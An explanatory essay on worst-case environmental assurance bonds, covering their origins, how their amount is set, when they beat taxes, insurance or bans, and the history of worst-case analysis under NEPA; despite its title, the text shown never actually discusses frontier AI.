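# Environmental assurance bonds sized to the worst case, and whether they could apply to frontier AI

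## What a worst-case assurance bond is and where the idea came from

An environmental assurance bond is money, or a guarantee of money, that a firm puts up before it begins an activity whose environmental effects are scientifically uncertain. A public body, the bond authority, holds the security for a set period. It returns the security if the feared harm does not occur, and otherwise uses it to repair the damage and possibly to compensate injured people. Deposits of this general kind are old, but the proposal that economists developed between 1971 and 1992 went further by tying the size of the deposit to the worst that might happen. Costanza and Perrings (1990) argued in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* for a bond equal to the current best estimate of the largest damage the activity could cause (the worst-case amount).

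An assurance bond is closer to a tenant's deposit than to the bonds investors buy, because the party that stands to lose the money is the one whose conduct helps decide whether the harm occurs. Nobody buys an assurance bond, and it raises no capital for the firm. An ordinary financial bond is a loan from investors, which the issuer spends and later repays with interest. A green bond is a loan of this kind that pays for environmental projects. Catastrophe bonds are also sold to investors, who earn a high yield but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs, such as a hurricane above a certain strength. Those investors can't influence the weather, so the threat of losing their money doesn't prevent the disaster.

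### The life of one bond

Suppose a firm wants to release a new industrial solvent. Some of its effects resemble those of solvents already in use, so the authority uses their record to estimate the expected cost of the damage at $5 million. Other effects have no precedent. The compound might persist in groundwater or harm organisms on which nobody has tested it, and at worst these unknown effects would cost a further $95 million. Adding the two amounts gives a bond of $100 million. This method follows *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities* (Perrings, 1989). Costanza and Perrings would instead charge the firm directly for the known damage and use the bond for the rest.

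Before the first drum leaves the factory, the firm places the $100 million in an interest-bearing escrow account, from which neither side can withdraw except on agreed conditions. At 4 percent the account earns $4 million a year, and the proposals differ on who should receive it. Perrings would give the interest to the authority for public research, so that research money grows with the size of the feared loss. In a parallel paper, *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, Perrings has the authority pay interest to the firm, though the rate may be below the market rate. Costanza and Perrings would return a portion to the firm. If the firm could earn 6 percent elsewhere, its carrying cost (what it loses by keeping the bond in place) is $6 million a year when it receives no interest and $2 million when it receives all of it.

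The authority reviews the amount at intervals. Suppose that in the third year field trials show that the solvent breaks down in groundwater within weeks, which rules out $40 million of the conjectured $95 million. The authority returns $40 million and keeps $60 million. Whether the trials are good enough depends on the refund test, which sets what someone must show, and to what standard, before the authority returns money. The authority could also raise the bond if a study uncovered a new hazard.

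In the eighth year the solvent gets into a town's wells, and cleaning them costs $25 million. The authority takes that sum from the bond, which is a partial forfeiture. No further harm appears before the term ends, so the firm receives the remaining $35 million. Leaving interest aside, it has recovered $75 million and lost $25 million, the cost of the damage it did. The firm had to tie up enough money to cover the worst case, but it lost only the cost of the actual damage. Costanza and Cornwell (1992) emphasize in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* that the firm never permanently pays for damage that remains hypothetical.

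### Why liability alone falls short

Most environmental statutes in the United States already make polluters liable for the damage they cause. In principle, a firm that expects to pay for all the harm it does has every reason to prevent it. A deposit addresses the risk that the firm will not have the money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses the legal term "judgment proof" for parties that cannot pay in full the amount for which a court has found them liable, and uses a model of accidents to study how they behave.

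Suppose a solvent firm has $20 million in assets and no insurance, and might cause an accident that does $100 million of harm. A court could award $100 million but collect only $20 million, so the firm faces at most a fifth of the cost. Now suppose the chance of the accident is one in fifty, and a containment system costing $1 million would eliminate it. The expected harm is $2 million, so the system is worth buying from society's point of view. But the firm's own expected loss is only $400,000, so it saves money by not buying the system. If the firm had $100 million of security at stake, its expected loss would rise to $2 million, and the system would be worth buying. (A firm this small could not post that sum in cash. It would need a surety, usually an insurer that guarantees the bond for a fee and can reclaim from the firm whatever it pays out.) The one-in-fifty chance is only illustrative,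 since the ratio of one fifth holds at any probability, even if nobody knows what the probability is.

Firms can escape their debts by dissolving as well as by going bankrupt. *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd 2001), a survey of American practice, describes firms that sell their assets piecemeal and dissolve before the damage comes to light, which is easier when a hazard takes decades to appear. Some may structure their business with this in mind. Boyd cites a comparison of American industries in 1967 and 1980 that attributed a 20 percent increase in the number of small corporations to the wish to avoid liability.

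No central register of unpaid environmental costs existed when Boyd wrote, so the total is hard to work out and only partial counts are available. The United States had an estimated 190,000 abandoned underground petroleum tanks. A federal fund for oil spills had recovered 19 percent of its spending from the parties responsible. Of 40 medium-sized waste disposal firms that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studied, 37 had estimated obligations larger than their net worth. Not all of these figures measure insolvency, because some tank owners were unwilling to pay or regulators could not find them. A claim on money the authority already holds would help in those cases too.

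Legislators have responded with financial assurance, which means any legally required proof that a firm can pay for future harm or clean-up. American law requires it for operations such as landfills, oil tankers, mines and nuclear power stations, and firms can provide it through insurance, trust funds, guarantees or bonds. A worst-case assurance bond is an unusually strict form of financial assurance, and three more familiar instruments resemble it in part. A pollution tax charges a firm for each unit of emissions at a rate based on an estimate of the damage, and the firm does not get the money back if the damage fails to appear. Liability insurance passes the loss to an insurer in return for a premium. *Minimum Asset Requirements And Compulsory Liability Insurances* (Shavell, 2004) found that compulsory cover weakens the incentive to reduce risk when insurers cannot observe how careful their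 clients are. An ordinary performance bond, which American law has required of federal building contractors since 1935, guarantees that a contractor will complete specified work, whereas a worst-case bond covers harm that nobody can specify in advance.

### From bottle deposits to paying for uncertainty

The deposit on a glass bottle is the simplest ancestor of the assurance bond. The buyer pays a little extra and gets it back by returning the bottle. *Deposit-Refund Systems in Practice and Theory* (2011) describes such schemes as a tax on consumption combined with a rebate on return, and lists car batteries, motor oil, tires and electronics among the goods they cover. The deposit need not equal the full cost of a littered bottle, only enough to make returning it worthwhile. It still reverses the usual presumption of innocence, as Cornwell and Costanza (1994) observed in *An experimental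 analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system*. Every buyer is charged in advance as a potential litterer and has to return the bottle to get the money back.

Robert Solow in 1971 and Edwin Mills in 1972 separately extended this logic from bottles to materials in general. Economists had by then begun to take seriously that mass is conserved, so whatever an economy takes from nature must eventually go back as waste. Solow and Mills proposed a materials-use fee, charged when someone acquired a material. In the passage that Perrings quotes, Solow set the fee at the social cost if the material went back to the environment "in the most harmful way possible". Users who disposed of it less harmfully would get money back, as with a bottle. The fee was attractive because an authority could collect it at the point of purchase even if it could not monitor all disposal.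 It was based on a worst case, but only the worst of several disposal methods whose effects were all known.

The solvent's unprecedented effects differ because their probabilities are unknown. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this uncertainty, to distinguish it from risk, where the probabilities are known. Costanza and Cornwell use driving as an example of risk, because there have been so many car accidents that insurers can set their rates and count on a profit. Their example of uncertainty is living near a dump that contains a newly synthesized toxic chemical. The neighbors' health may be in danger, but there is no record from which to work out the odds. Costanza and Cornwell treat risk and uncertainty as regions on one scale of ignorance and place most important environmental problems towards the uncertain end.

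In 1989, Perrings adapted the bond to deal with uncertainty about unexpected harms, such as the severe birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide. Markets give an innovating firm little reason to look for such harms, because nobody can trade in a harm that nobody has foreseen. Perrings divided each new activity into parts with a track record, which have an expected cost, and parts without a track record, for which the authority must imagine the worst outcome. The parallel paper calls this worst outcome the "maximum conjectured loss". The 1989 version uses the "worst believable case", which is slightly different because it depends on how much an outcome would surprise the decision-maker. In Perrings's example, the Chernobyl accident may not have changed the probability of a meltdown at similar plants, but it made a meltdown much easier to believe in.

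This gave the deposit a new purpose, which was to encourage research. Because the bond would shrink as research removed uncertainty, a profit-seeking firm would keep paying for studies until another dollar of research saved only a dollar in the cost of the bond. If the bond was too expensive for the activity to be profitable, the firm would delay the launch and continue the research, or give up. Perrings acknowledged an obvious weakness, which is that research paid for by firms tends to understate the harm their products do.

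The following year, Costanza and Perrings expanded this device for encouraging research into a general system of regulation. They thought that existing rules encouraged lawsuits and obfuscation, involved government in the internal workings of firms and discouraged long-term solutions. Their scheme separated the charge for known damage from the bond for possible damage, and provided for escrow. Most importantly, the firm would get its money back if and only if it could prove that the suspected damage had not happened or would not happen. Under conventional rules, a regulator who suspects the solvent has to build a case against it, whereas the bond keeps costing the firm money until the doubt is resolved.

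The last step was to connect the bond to two principles that were already widely supported. The precautionary principle holds that regulators should act to prevent potential environmental harm without waiting for certainty. The polluter pays principle holds that whoever causes environmental damage should bear its cost. Costanza and Cornwell accepted both, but thought a regulator could not use them to determine how much to charge a solvent firm when it applied for permission. The precautionary principle calls for committing resources now to guard against later harm, but does not specify how many resources to commit or which of the many possible harms to guard against. The polluter pays principle requires a figure for the damage, and if the damage is uncertain, it is unclear how much the polluter should pay and when.

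The "precautionary polluter pays principle", or 4P, combines the two principles by requiring the polluter to deposit the worst-case cost before the activity begins. The argument for requiring the money in advance relies on experiments with "social traps", situations in which immediate rewards draw people into later losses. According to Costanza and Cornwell, several of these studies had found that the time at which people learn of a cost matters more than how large they expect it to be. If so, the prospect of a lawsuit in twenty years may do little to change a decision that an immediate deposit would change.

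The first answer is less secure. Costanza and Cornwell argue that scientists can describe the limits of what might happen even when they cannot say how likely any of it is, noting that the greenhouse effect was on record almost a century before it became a public concern. But those limits are only as reliable as the list of known possibilities, and Perrings's argument assumes that this list is incomplete for a truly new activity. Perrings conceded that surprises would remain whatever the size of the bond.

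Costanza and Cornwell proposed bonds for property development, toxic chemicals and carbon dioxide emissions, but actual practice was far more modest. In 1994 Cornwell and Costanza could name three kinds of American firms that had to post environmental bonds: operators of underground injection wells, companies drilling for oil and gas on public land, and loggers using public roads. The first two groups' bonds guaranteed that wells would be plugged and land restored, work whose cost an engineer can estimate in advance. Even bonds for this kind of work could fail. Costanza and Cornwell noted that some mining companies had posted so little for reclaiming their sites that forfeiting the bond was cheaper than doing the work.

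## Deciding whether an activity should be bonded, taxed, insured or banned

Instead of requiring a bond, a regulator who receives the solvent firm's application could tax the solvent, make the firm buy liability insurance, refuse permission, or approve the product and leave anyone it injures to sue. Each of these alternatives suits some activities. The case for a bond rests largely on their problems when nobody knows how much harm to expect.

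A tax suits damage that the authority can predict. The solvent's familiar effects have an expected cost of $5 million, and a charge of that size makes the firm take them into account without anyone holding security for years. The further $95 million of conjectured damage is harder to tax. Suppose the authority guesses that the worst outcome has a one-in-ten chance and adds $9.5 million to the bill. If the solvent proves harmless, the firm has paid $9.5 million for nothing, and if the worst happens, the authority is $85.5 million short. Such errors would average out over many firms if the hazard were familiar, but a new hazard may involve only one firm, and the one-in-ten figure was itself a guess. The legal scholar Douglas Kysar (2010), in *Ecologic*, raises this objection to pollution taxes and auctioned permits in general. An authority that overestimates the long-run damage will discourage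 useful activity, whereas it can refund the part of a bond that it doesn't need.

Insurers need some record of past losses to set a premium. Nanotechnology, which uses materials and devices of 100 nanometers or less, had almost no such record when Lin (2007) proposed a bond for it in *Size Matters* for that reason. The reinsurer Swiss Re had warned that the risks were unforeseeable and that losses could recur and accumulate. Some commentators suggested a law modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear power, so that the government would cap private liability and pay for damage above the cap. Lin objected that a company with this protection would have less reason to study its own product. Ordinary liability can discourage research too, since a firm that tests its product and finds a hazard has produced evidence that a future plaintiff could use.

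A ban prevents the damage altogether, so it is the obvious choice when the harm would be grave and permanent. But it also gives up the activity's benefits, and nobody can check afterwards how large they would have been. Lin rejected a ban on nanomaterials because there was little data on their health effects and the possible benefits were large. A ban was also politically unlikely when the world was spending about $9 billion a year on the research, and much of the work would probably have moved abroad.

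These options can be combined. Lin would ban the sale of nanomaterials that fail quick toxicity tests until the manufacturer demonstrates a safe way to use them, and require bonds for those that pass. Costanza and Cornwell also wanted bonds to complement other regulation rather than replace it.

### Humility about markets and about nature

Kysar's argument for bonds starts from a long dispute between two schools of regulation. One favors cost-benefit analysis, in which officials estimate the monetary value of a rule's effects and adopt the rule only if the benefits exceed the costs. The other favors the precautionary principle. Kysar thinks each school takes complexity seriously in one place and overlooks it in another.

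Supporters of cost-benefit analysis expect regulation to go wrong because people change their behavior to get around rules, industries capture the agencies that oversee them, and side effects appear in markets nobody had considered. They therefore think regulators should have to prove their case in numbers before they intervene. But producing those numbers means treating nature as something officials can model and manage. Kysar likens this to central planning of the environment by people who would abhor central planning of the economy.

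The costs of disturbing an ecosystem can be hard to foresee. Around Alaska's Aleutian Islands, a decline in forage fish reduced the number of seals and sea lions, so the killer whales that had fed on them began eating sea otters. Without the otters, sea urchins multiplied and ate the kelp forests. An analyst assessing a plan to catch more forage fish would probably not have listed kelp among the costs. Complex systems also produce extreme events far more often than a bell curve would predict, so an average of past outcomes can be badly misleading.

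Supporters of precaution make the opposite mistake. They expect surprises from nature and so put the burden of proof on whoever wants to disturb it, but they pay less attention to what happens when a regulator disturbs a market. Blocking the solvent might keep factories using a more toxic one. Kysar concedes that the evidence for such effects was fairly weak, but points out that precaution is supposed to prevent people from dismissing a danger because the evidence is incomplete.

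When information is scarce, cost-benefit analysis therefore tends to permit activities that turn out to be harmful, which Kysar calls a Type I error, while precaution tends to block activities that would have been harmless, a Type II error. (A statistician who starts from the assumption of no harm would swap these labels.) In the table below, the first two rows follow Kysar's table, and the other two extend it to bonds.

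| Approach | If the solvent is harmful | If the solvent is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis, tending to permit | Type I error: the damage occurs | The public gets the benefit |
| Precaution, tending to block | The public avoids the damage | Type II error: the public loses the benefit |
| A bond the firm can afford | The damage occurs and the firm pays for it | The public gets the benefit and the firm pays the carrying cost |
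| A bond the firm cannot afford | The public avoids the damage | The public loses the benefit |

Kysar calls the attitude behind a bond "symmetric humility". The authority admits it can't predict what a solvent will do in the groundwater, so it asks for enough money to cover the worst plausible outcome. It also admits it can't predict what the solvent is worth, so it lets the firm decide whether to go ahead at that price. Because safer products need smaller bonds, investors have a reason to prefer them.

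The third row of the table shows a limit to this. If the solvent is harmful, an affordable bond may not prevent the damage. The bond makes the firm more careful beforehand and provides money afterwards, which is enough for a town that needs its wells cleaned. It is much less satisfactory if the solvent wipes out a species, because money can't repair that damage. Some damage to ecosystems is also beyond repair. Kysar writes that if a nanoparticle destroyed a habitat's zooplankton and algae spread in their place, even the most skilled manager couldn't restore the original balance.

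### When the bond is so large that it works as a ban

If the bond is unaffordable, the outcomes in the last row of the table are the same as under precaution. When a bond becomes unaffordable depends on its carrying cost as well as the hazard. The $100 million bond in the solvent example costs the firm $2 million a year if the firm receives all the interest and $6 million if it receives none. If the solvent earns $4 million a year, the firm makes a profit before any forfeiture when it receives all the interest, but receiving none amounts to a ban, even though the solvent is equally hazardous in both cases.

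If no surety will provide a bond at a price the industry can afford, that is weaker evidence against the activity than Kysar suggests. Kysar considers it powerful evidence that the possible harms are significant relative to the possible benefits, and says supporters of precaution would be relieved that the activity won't proceed. But David Gerard, an economist whom Kysar quotes, notes that sureties may respond to uncertainty by charging more, demanding collateral or refusing to write the bond. A surety may therefore refuse only because it has no past record from which to judge the risk. What an industry can afford also depends on its profits, which can be much smaller than the benefit to everyone else. If the solvent replaced a cleaner that was making factory workers ill, the savings in medical care would help pay for the bond only to the extent that customers paid more for the product.

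The symmetry fails when a firm cannot afford the bond. The authority is then as cautious about nature as before, but it no longer leaves the decision to the market. Such a bond still differs from a ban in that a firm that could afford $60 million has a reason to pay for trials that would rule out $40 million of the worst case, without having to resolve the rest of the uncertainty. This works if the firm can do the research before it posts the bond, which Lin's scheme allows by applying the bond to products on the market and not to research and development. Lin expects small companies to concentrate on research and bring in larger partners to post the bond, much as small drug developers do.

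Limiting the scale of an activity can also make a bond affordable. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) gives the basic rule as "no bond, no market", but suggests that small enterprises whose risks are unlikely and relatively contained could post smaller bonds, which would grow with the business. The solvent firm might start with one sealed factory, where even the worst leak would be cheap to clean up. Someone would have to track the firm's growth, and the agency doubts that every government could do this.

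In the same report, Robert Costanza proposes a bond for deep-water drilling, using the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico as his example. He puts the potential damage from such an accident at between $34 billion and $670 billion, and imagines that a scientific panel had set a bond of $50 billion before drilling began. He gives the previous liability limit as $50 million. The oil company responsible, BP, had a market value of $189 billion before the spill. A $50 billion bond would have tied up about a quarter of that, while a bond at the top of the range would have been more than three times BP's market value. Whether the bond allowed deep-water drilling or effectively banned it would thus depend on which figure the panel picked, and a strict worst-case rule points towards the higher one.

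Costanza's main hope was that a bond would have led BP to find ways to make drilling safer. An acoustic blowout preventer, a device for shutting off a runaway well, would have cost $500,000. At the solvent firm's lower carrying cost of 2 percent, a $50 billion bond costs $1 billion a year. If the panel had reduced the bond by even a tenth of 1 percent because of the device, BP would have saved $1 million a year, twice the device's price. But a panel that sizes the bond to the worst case should give credit for such a device only if it shrinks the largest possible spill, not if it only makes that spill less likely.

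### The conditions for a bond to work

Economists had already studied similar bonds in the workplace, where workers who forfeit a bond if caught shirking have a reason to keep working when nobody is watching. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) used this research to identify three weaknesses of environmental bonds: moral hazard, a shortage of ready money and legal restrictions. Moral hazard can affect the party holding the money, since an employer may be tempted to find fault with good work, and a regulator to keep a bond that a careful firm has earned back.

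Shogren and colleagues expect bonds to work best when there are few parties, the authority can observe their conduct, and the arrangement has a fixed end date. Kysar cites them for a further condition, that the authority should already know what the damage would cost. An uncertain harm cannot meet that condition. Kysar replies that a worst-case bond is meant partly to produce the missing knowledge. This is a fair answer if research can produce it within a reasonable time, but the other conditions still matter.

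An activity is easier to bond when few parties do it, and the number of parties has little to do with how uncertain the harm is. One company making a new solvent and a million households spraying their lawns may be equally unsure of what they are doing to the groundwater, but the company is far easier to bond. Costanza and Cornwell still wanted bonds for toxic chemicals to cover farmers and homeowners. Shogren and colleagues took farm pollution as their motivating example, which is a hard case because rain washes fertilizer off hundreds of fields into the same river, and a water sample won't show which farmer used too much. The authority would hold hundreds of bonds with no good way to tell whose to return. Another economist, Frank Wätzold, recommended bonds mainly where polluters are few, because it is costly to collect bonds, monitor polluters and return the money.

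An authority could instead bond the manufacturer. Lin cites a proposal to do this for genetically modified crops, on the grounds that seed companies are fewer and richer than farmers. Bonding the manufacturer makes the scheme manageable but weakens the incentive for the farmer, who decides how to use the product and no longer has a deposit at stake.

Carbon dioxide is an even poorer fit for a bond. The damage depends on the world's total emissions, so one power company can't earn a refund by showing that its own share did no harm. It would have to wait decades to learn how the climate had responded to everyone's emissions. But the company can control how much it emits, and an authority can measure and tax that amount each year. Costanza and Cornwell preferred a bond to a carbon tax because the tax would depend on highly uncertain estimates of which emissions are safe, but uncertainty about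 the damage is not enough to make a bond the better choice.

The requirement that conduct be observable is harder to meet, because an authority that doesn't know what the hazard is can't know which precautions to look for. A worst-case bond partly avoids this problem because the firm loses the bond if it causes harm, whether or not it was careless. Smith (2022), in *Can environmental bonds manage policy-induced risks?*, takes this approach furthest, with a bond that works alongside futures markets. The firm pays if its activity leads to a specified bad outcome within a defined period, and nobody has to establish fault. But someone must still trace the outcome to the firm, and the outcome must have been specified in advance. This excludes the kind of unforeseen harm that first led Perrings to propose bonds for new products.

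Lin's scheme for nanomaterials meets the conditions better than most. It covers only free nanomaterials, such as loose particles in cosmetics, not those fixed inside larger objects, such as electronic components. The manufacturer or distributor posts the bond, so relatively few parties are involved. Harm is difficult to trace because the particles are too small to detect with visible light, although other methods exist. An independent scientific board would analyze the worst case, partly by comparing the material with substances whose toxicity is known, and the EPA would set the bond amount. Any money not refunded would go into a trust fund instead of to the EPA, to reduce the agency's temptation to keep bonds without cause. Costanza and Cornwell had similarly wanted a quasi-judicial body to settle disputes over refunds, and saw a case for an independent agency to administer the bonds.

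### Harm that outlasts the bond

Lin's bond would last fifteen years, or long enough to produce a reasonable amount of evidence on toxicity. Since each bond covers one year's operations, a company that stayed in business could have fifteen outstanding at once. Fifteen years may still be too short, because some scientists compare carbon nanotubes to asbestos, which causes diseases that often appear several decades after exposure. A longer term would cover more of the harm but would also increase the carrying cost, and a company may not survive that long.

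The problem is most severe for carbon storage, where carbon dioxide injected underground must stay there indefinitely. Held and Edenhofer (2008), in *CCS-Bonds as a superior instrument to incentivize secure carbon sequestration*, proposed special bonds because storage on a massive scale would pose an unprecedented challenge for regulators. Gerard and Wilson (2009), in *Environmental bonds and the challenge of long-term carbon sequestration*, doubted that sureties would guarantee a bond so far into an uncertain future. As Kysar describes their plan, the operator first posts a bond. A pooled fund, paid for by the industry and publicly managed, later replaces the bond, and the government eventually takes over all responsibility and liability.

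This arrangement gives the operator something to lose while it chooses the site and injects the gas. It makes sense if bad choices at that stage show up early. If a badly chosen site starts leaking only after the handover, other companies or taxpayers will pay, so the operator will have had too little reason to choose a better one. Kysar suggests the same sequence for nanotechnology, as an alternative to letting an unaffordable bond act as a ban. This sequence lets more activity continue, but it moves the long-term risk to the public.

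Hydraulic fracturing, in which companies pump fluid underground at high pressure to release oil and gas, raises the further question of whether bonds or insurance should cover the less certain harms. Dana and Wiseman (2014), in *A Market Approach to Regulating the Energy Revolution*, argued that a patchwork of state rules was failing to prevent contamination from tens of thousands of new wells. In a presentation, they attributed this partly to the newness of the technology, wells moving closer to towns, and political pressure that made it hard for state agencies to act even on good information. Their proposal uses both bonds and insurance, and distinguishes relatively certain risks in the short or medium term, such as wastewater spills, from uncertain ones that may take much longer to appear.

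*Bond What You Know and Insure What You Don't* (Early 2015), a reply from a lawyer who works with mining and drilling companies, recommends surety bonds for certain risks and insurance for uncertain ones. Costanza and Perrings had recommended almost the reverse, with bonds for future costs that commercial insurers can't calculate. Much of the disagreement arises because the two proposals use "bond" differently and address different degrees of uncertainty. The surety bonds familiar in mining and drilling guarantee work of predictable cost, such as plugging a well. Insurers can't tell whether a particular well will leak in twenty years, but they can learn from thousands of similar wells and eventually set a premium. Nobody has a comparable record for the solvent's unprecedented effects. If neither an insurer nor a surety will cover them, the remaining security is the firm's own money, which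 is what Costanza and Perrings had in mind.

### Sorting the candidates

The solvent is a good candidate for a bond, provided that its effects are like the contamination of the town's wells, which appeared within the term and could be cleaned up. A regulator can sort other activities by working through five questions:

1. **Is there a record from which to estimate the damage?** If there is, a tax or insurance will usually do the job without tying up so much money. This covers the solvent's known effects and, as experience builds up, many of the risks of fracturing.
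2. **Could money repair the worst harm or compensate for it?** If it couldn't, the regulator should consider a ban or strict limits first, and use a bond only as an extra deterrent.
3. **Are there a few identifiable parties whose choices affect the harm?** Farm runoff and carbon dioxide fail here. A tax on the product or the emissions is easier to run, and bonding the manufacturer may sometimes work.
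4. **Would someone detect the harm, and trace it to the firm, before the bond ends?** If the harm is likely to appear later, as with stored carbon, the regulator needs a fund that takes over from the bond, and must accept a weaker incentive.
5. **Can the firm afford the bond, or bring it within reach through research or a smaller trial?** If it can't, requiring the bond amounts to a ban, and the regulator should first weigh the benefits that the public would lose.

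## Setting the amount of the bond

Once the authority has decided to require a bond for the solvent, it must set the amount. Kysar considers this the hardest part of the scheme, both analytically and in practice. The $100 million in the solvent example was the sum of an expected loss and a conjectured one, and a firm or its opponents could contest almost every input to that calculation.

### Perrings's formula

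Perrings's *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* gives the fullest statement of the method. The authority averages the possible outcomes of the solvent's familiar effects, weighting them by probabilities taken from experience. For the unfamiliar effects, it imagines how badly other activities, such as farming, fishing or supplying water, might do if the solvent turned out to be as harmful as anyone can conjecture. It then compares that with how they would do if only the familiar effects occurred. The difference is the maximum conjectured loss. Because the comparison starts from the familiar effects, the damage they cause isn't counted twice.

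In plain notation, for harm that would arrive T years from now:

E = L ÷ (1 + d)ᵀ

C = M ÷ (1 + d)ᵀ

B = G(E + C)

- L is the expected loss from the parts of the activity that have precedents, with an allowance for the burden of living with a risk.
- M is the maximum conjectured loss from the parts that have none.
- d is the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which society marks down future costs.
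- E and C are the present values of L and M.
- G is the rule that turns their sum into a bond.
- B is the bond.

If the harms would arrive at different times or fall on different industries, the authority calculates each one separately and adds them up. Perrings requires only that the rule G make the bond rise with the total and equal zero when the total is zero. The simplest rule makes the bond equal to the total. Under that rule, the solvent's bond is $100 million if the $5 million and $95 million are already present values. A rule that charged half the total would also satisfy both conditions, so people who accept the rest of the formula can still disagree about the size of the bond.

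The sum counts a dollar of conjectured loss as much as a dollar of expected loss, with no reduction for the chance that the conjectured loss never happens. Perrings defends this by assuming that society is averse to risk, and notes that a society that enjoyed risk would focus on the largest conjectured gain instead. If an unfamiliar effect might turn out either well or badly, the formula counts only the bad outcome.

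Costanza and Perrings prefer to charge separately for known damage. The solvent firm would then pay a $5 million charge and post a $95 million bond. It still hands over $100 million at the start, but it can't expect the $5 million back. Under the combined formula, it might recover some of that money if the familiar effects did less damage than usual.

Discounting can change the amount a great deal. A loss of $100 million thirty years from now has a present value of $41 million at a discount rate of 3 percent, but only $13 million at 7 percent. A bond of $41 million would cover the loss if it earned 3 percent and the interest stayed in the account. If the firm takes the interest each year, the authority has to keep raising the bond as the date approaches. The formula produces these increases because T is smaller each time the authority recalculates.

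But the authority has to know T, the time the harm would take to appear. Perrings assumes that it does, and that only the direction and size of the effect are uncertain, on the grounds that scientists understand things like food chains reasonably well. That is generous for a new compound. If nobody knows whether the harm would take five years or fifty, it would be safer not to discount the conjectured loss at all.

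### Revising the amount as knowledge changes

The authority recalculates the bond in every period, so a bond against harm ten years away could change ten times. Suppose the solvent's $95 million consists of $60 million for a contaminated aquifer and $35 million for a poisoned fishery. In the earlier example, field trials showed that the solvent broke down within weeks, which ruled out $40 million of the loss. More thorough trials might have shown that it never reached the aquifer. That would have ruled out the worst pathway altogether, cutting the conjectured loss to $35 million and the bond to $40 million. (Costanza and Perrings would cut their bond from $95 million to $35 million and leave the charge for known damage alone.)

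The worst outcome is $95 million only if the solvent could damage both the aquifer and the fishery. If it could damage either one but not both, perhaps because a compound that sinks into the ground never reaches the sea, the worst outcome would be $60 million. Research showing that the fishery was safe would then save the firm no money, so the firm would have a reason to study only the aquifer. The authority therefore has to decide which harms could happen together before it can work out what any piece of research is worth.

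Research can also lower the bond without making the solvent any safer. Suppose a study finds that the solvent has a one-in-ten chance of contaminating the aquifer. The $60 million loss now has a known probability, so it moves from the conjectured part of the formula to the expected part, where it counts as $6 million. The bond becomes $5 million plus $6 million plus $35 million, or $46 million, with a little more for the burden of the risk. That would not cover the $60 million loss if the contamination happened.

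An insurer can cover a loss once its odds are known, and Perrings expects ordinary contracts to take over from the bond as uncertainty falls. But the firm won't necessarily buy the insurance voluntarily, so the authority should require cover for the full $60 million before it releases the money.

Perrings suggests a fixed bond when the harm would appear long after the project has ended, because there may be nothing to learn while the firm is still operating. Carbon storage is close to this case. A fixed bond still provides money, but it gives the firm little reason to do research.

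### Where conjecture has to stop

Perrings asks the authority to imagine the worst outcome but gives no rule for excluding far-fetched ones. An opponent of the solvent could suggest that it might sterilize every river on the continent, and nobody could disprove this from experience. Costanza and Cornwell wanted scientists to concentrate on the "worst edge" of the known possibilities. As a precedent, they cited the worst-case analysis that the United States had required in environmental reviews, but they wrote in 1992, six years after the government dropped the requirement. The most useful part of this history for a bond authority is what replaced the requirement.

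The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead with them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, issued regulations on how to do this. Under these regulations, an agency could proceed without important information that was unobtainable or exorbitantly expensive, but it had to describe the worst case and give some indication of how probable it was.

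In 1983 the Council on Environmental Quality proposed requiring agencies to analyze a worst case only if its probability passed an initial threshold. It withdrew the proposal after some people objected that this would weaken the study of unlikely disasters. When it made its next proposal, the Council was worried that courts were pushing agencies beyond the "rule of reason", under which a review need only go as far as is reasonable (Council on Environmental Quality, 1985).

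The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) dropped the requirement for worst-case analysis in its final rule, saying that such analysis could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Agencies still had to consider low-probability catastrophes, but only if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not based on pure conjecture, and was within the rule of reason. They also had to disclose what information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarize the credible evidence, and evaluate the effects using generally accepted scientific methods.

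The Environmental Law Reporter (1985) observed that the new test, as proposed, seemed to give an agency considerable power to decide which impacts were worth considering at all. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1989), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, continued to require worst-case analysis, reasoning that the duty came from court decisions older than the Council's regulation.

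In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a ski resort in a national forest, the Supreme Court held unanimously that NEPA does not require a worst-case analysis. It found that the earlier decisions had only required agencies to describe environmental effects despite uncertainty. The Court also thought the Council on Environmental Quality had good reason to change its rule, since the old one could distort decisions by overemphasizing highly speculative harms.

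Less than six weeks before the ruling, the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil. A law review note, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, calls the timing ironic. An agency applying the Council's test honestly would have had to consider a huge spill, because tankers had run aground before and there was plenty of evidence that one could happen, even if it was unlikely. The spill is therefore not a good argument against the test.

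The test is no longer a government-wide rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order under which the Council had issued its regulations, and the following month the Council removed them all. It confirmed the decision in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), reasoning that it had no authority to bind other agencies without the order. The repeal is therefore little evidence of whether the test worked.

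NEPA remains in force, and each agency now follows its own procedures. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that many of these are nonbinding guidance, which a new administration can change more easily than a regulation. The Interior Department rescinded over 80 percent of its NEPA regulations in February 2026 and moved its policies to a handbook, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law reported in *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. A bond authority could still borrow the 1986 test, but it would be wise to put the test in the law that creates the bonds, because a surety can hardly price a guarantee if the definition of a plausible disaster may change after the next election.

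### Using the test for a bond

The 1986 test suits a bond better than the probability threshold the Council considered in 1983, because nobody knows the probability of an unprecedented harm, but an authority can still have evidence that it could happen. If the solvent resists, in laboratory tests, the bacteria that break down similar compounds, that is credible evidence that it might persist in groundwater, even though the tests don't show how often this would happen. There is no comparable evidence that the solvent would sterilize a continent's rivers.

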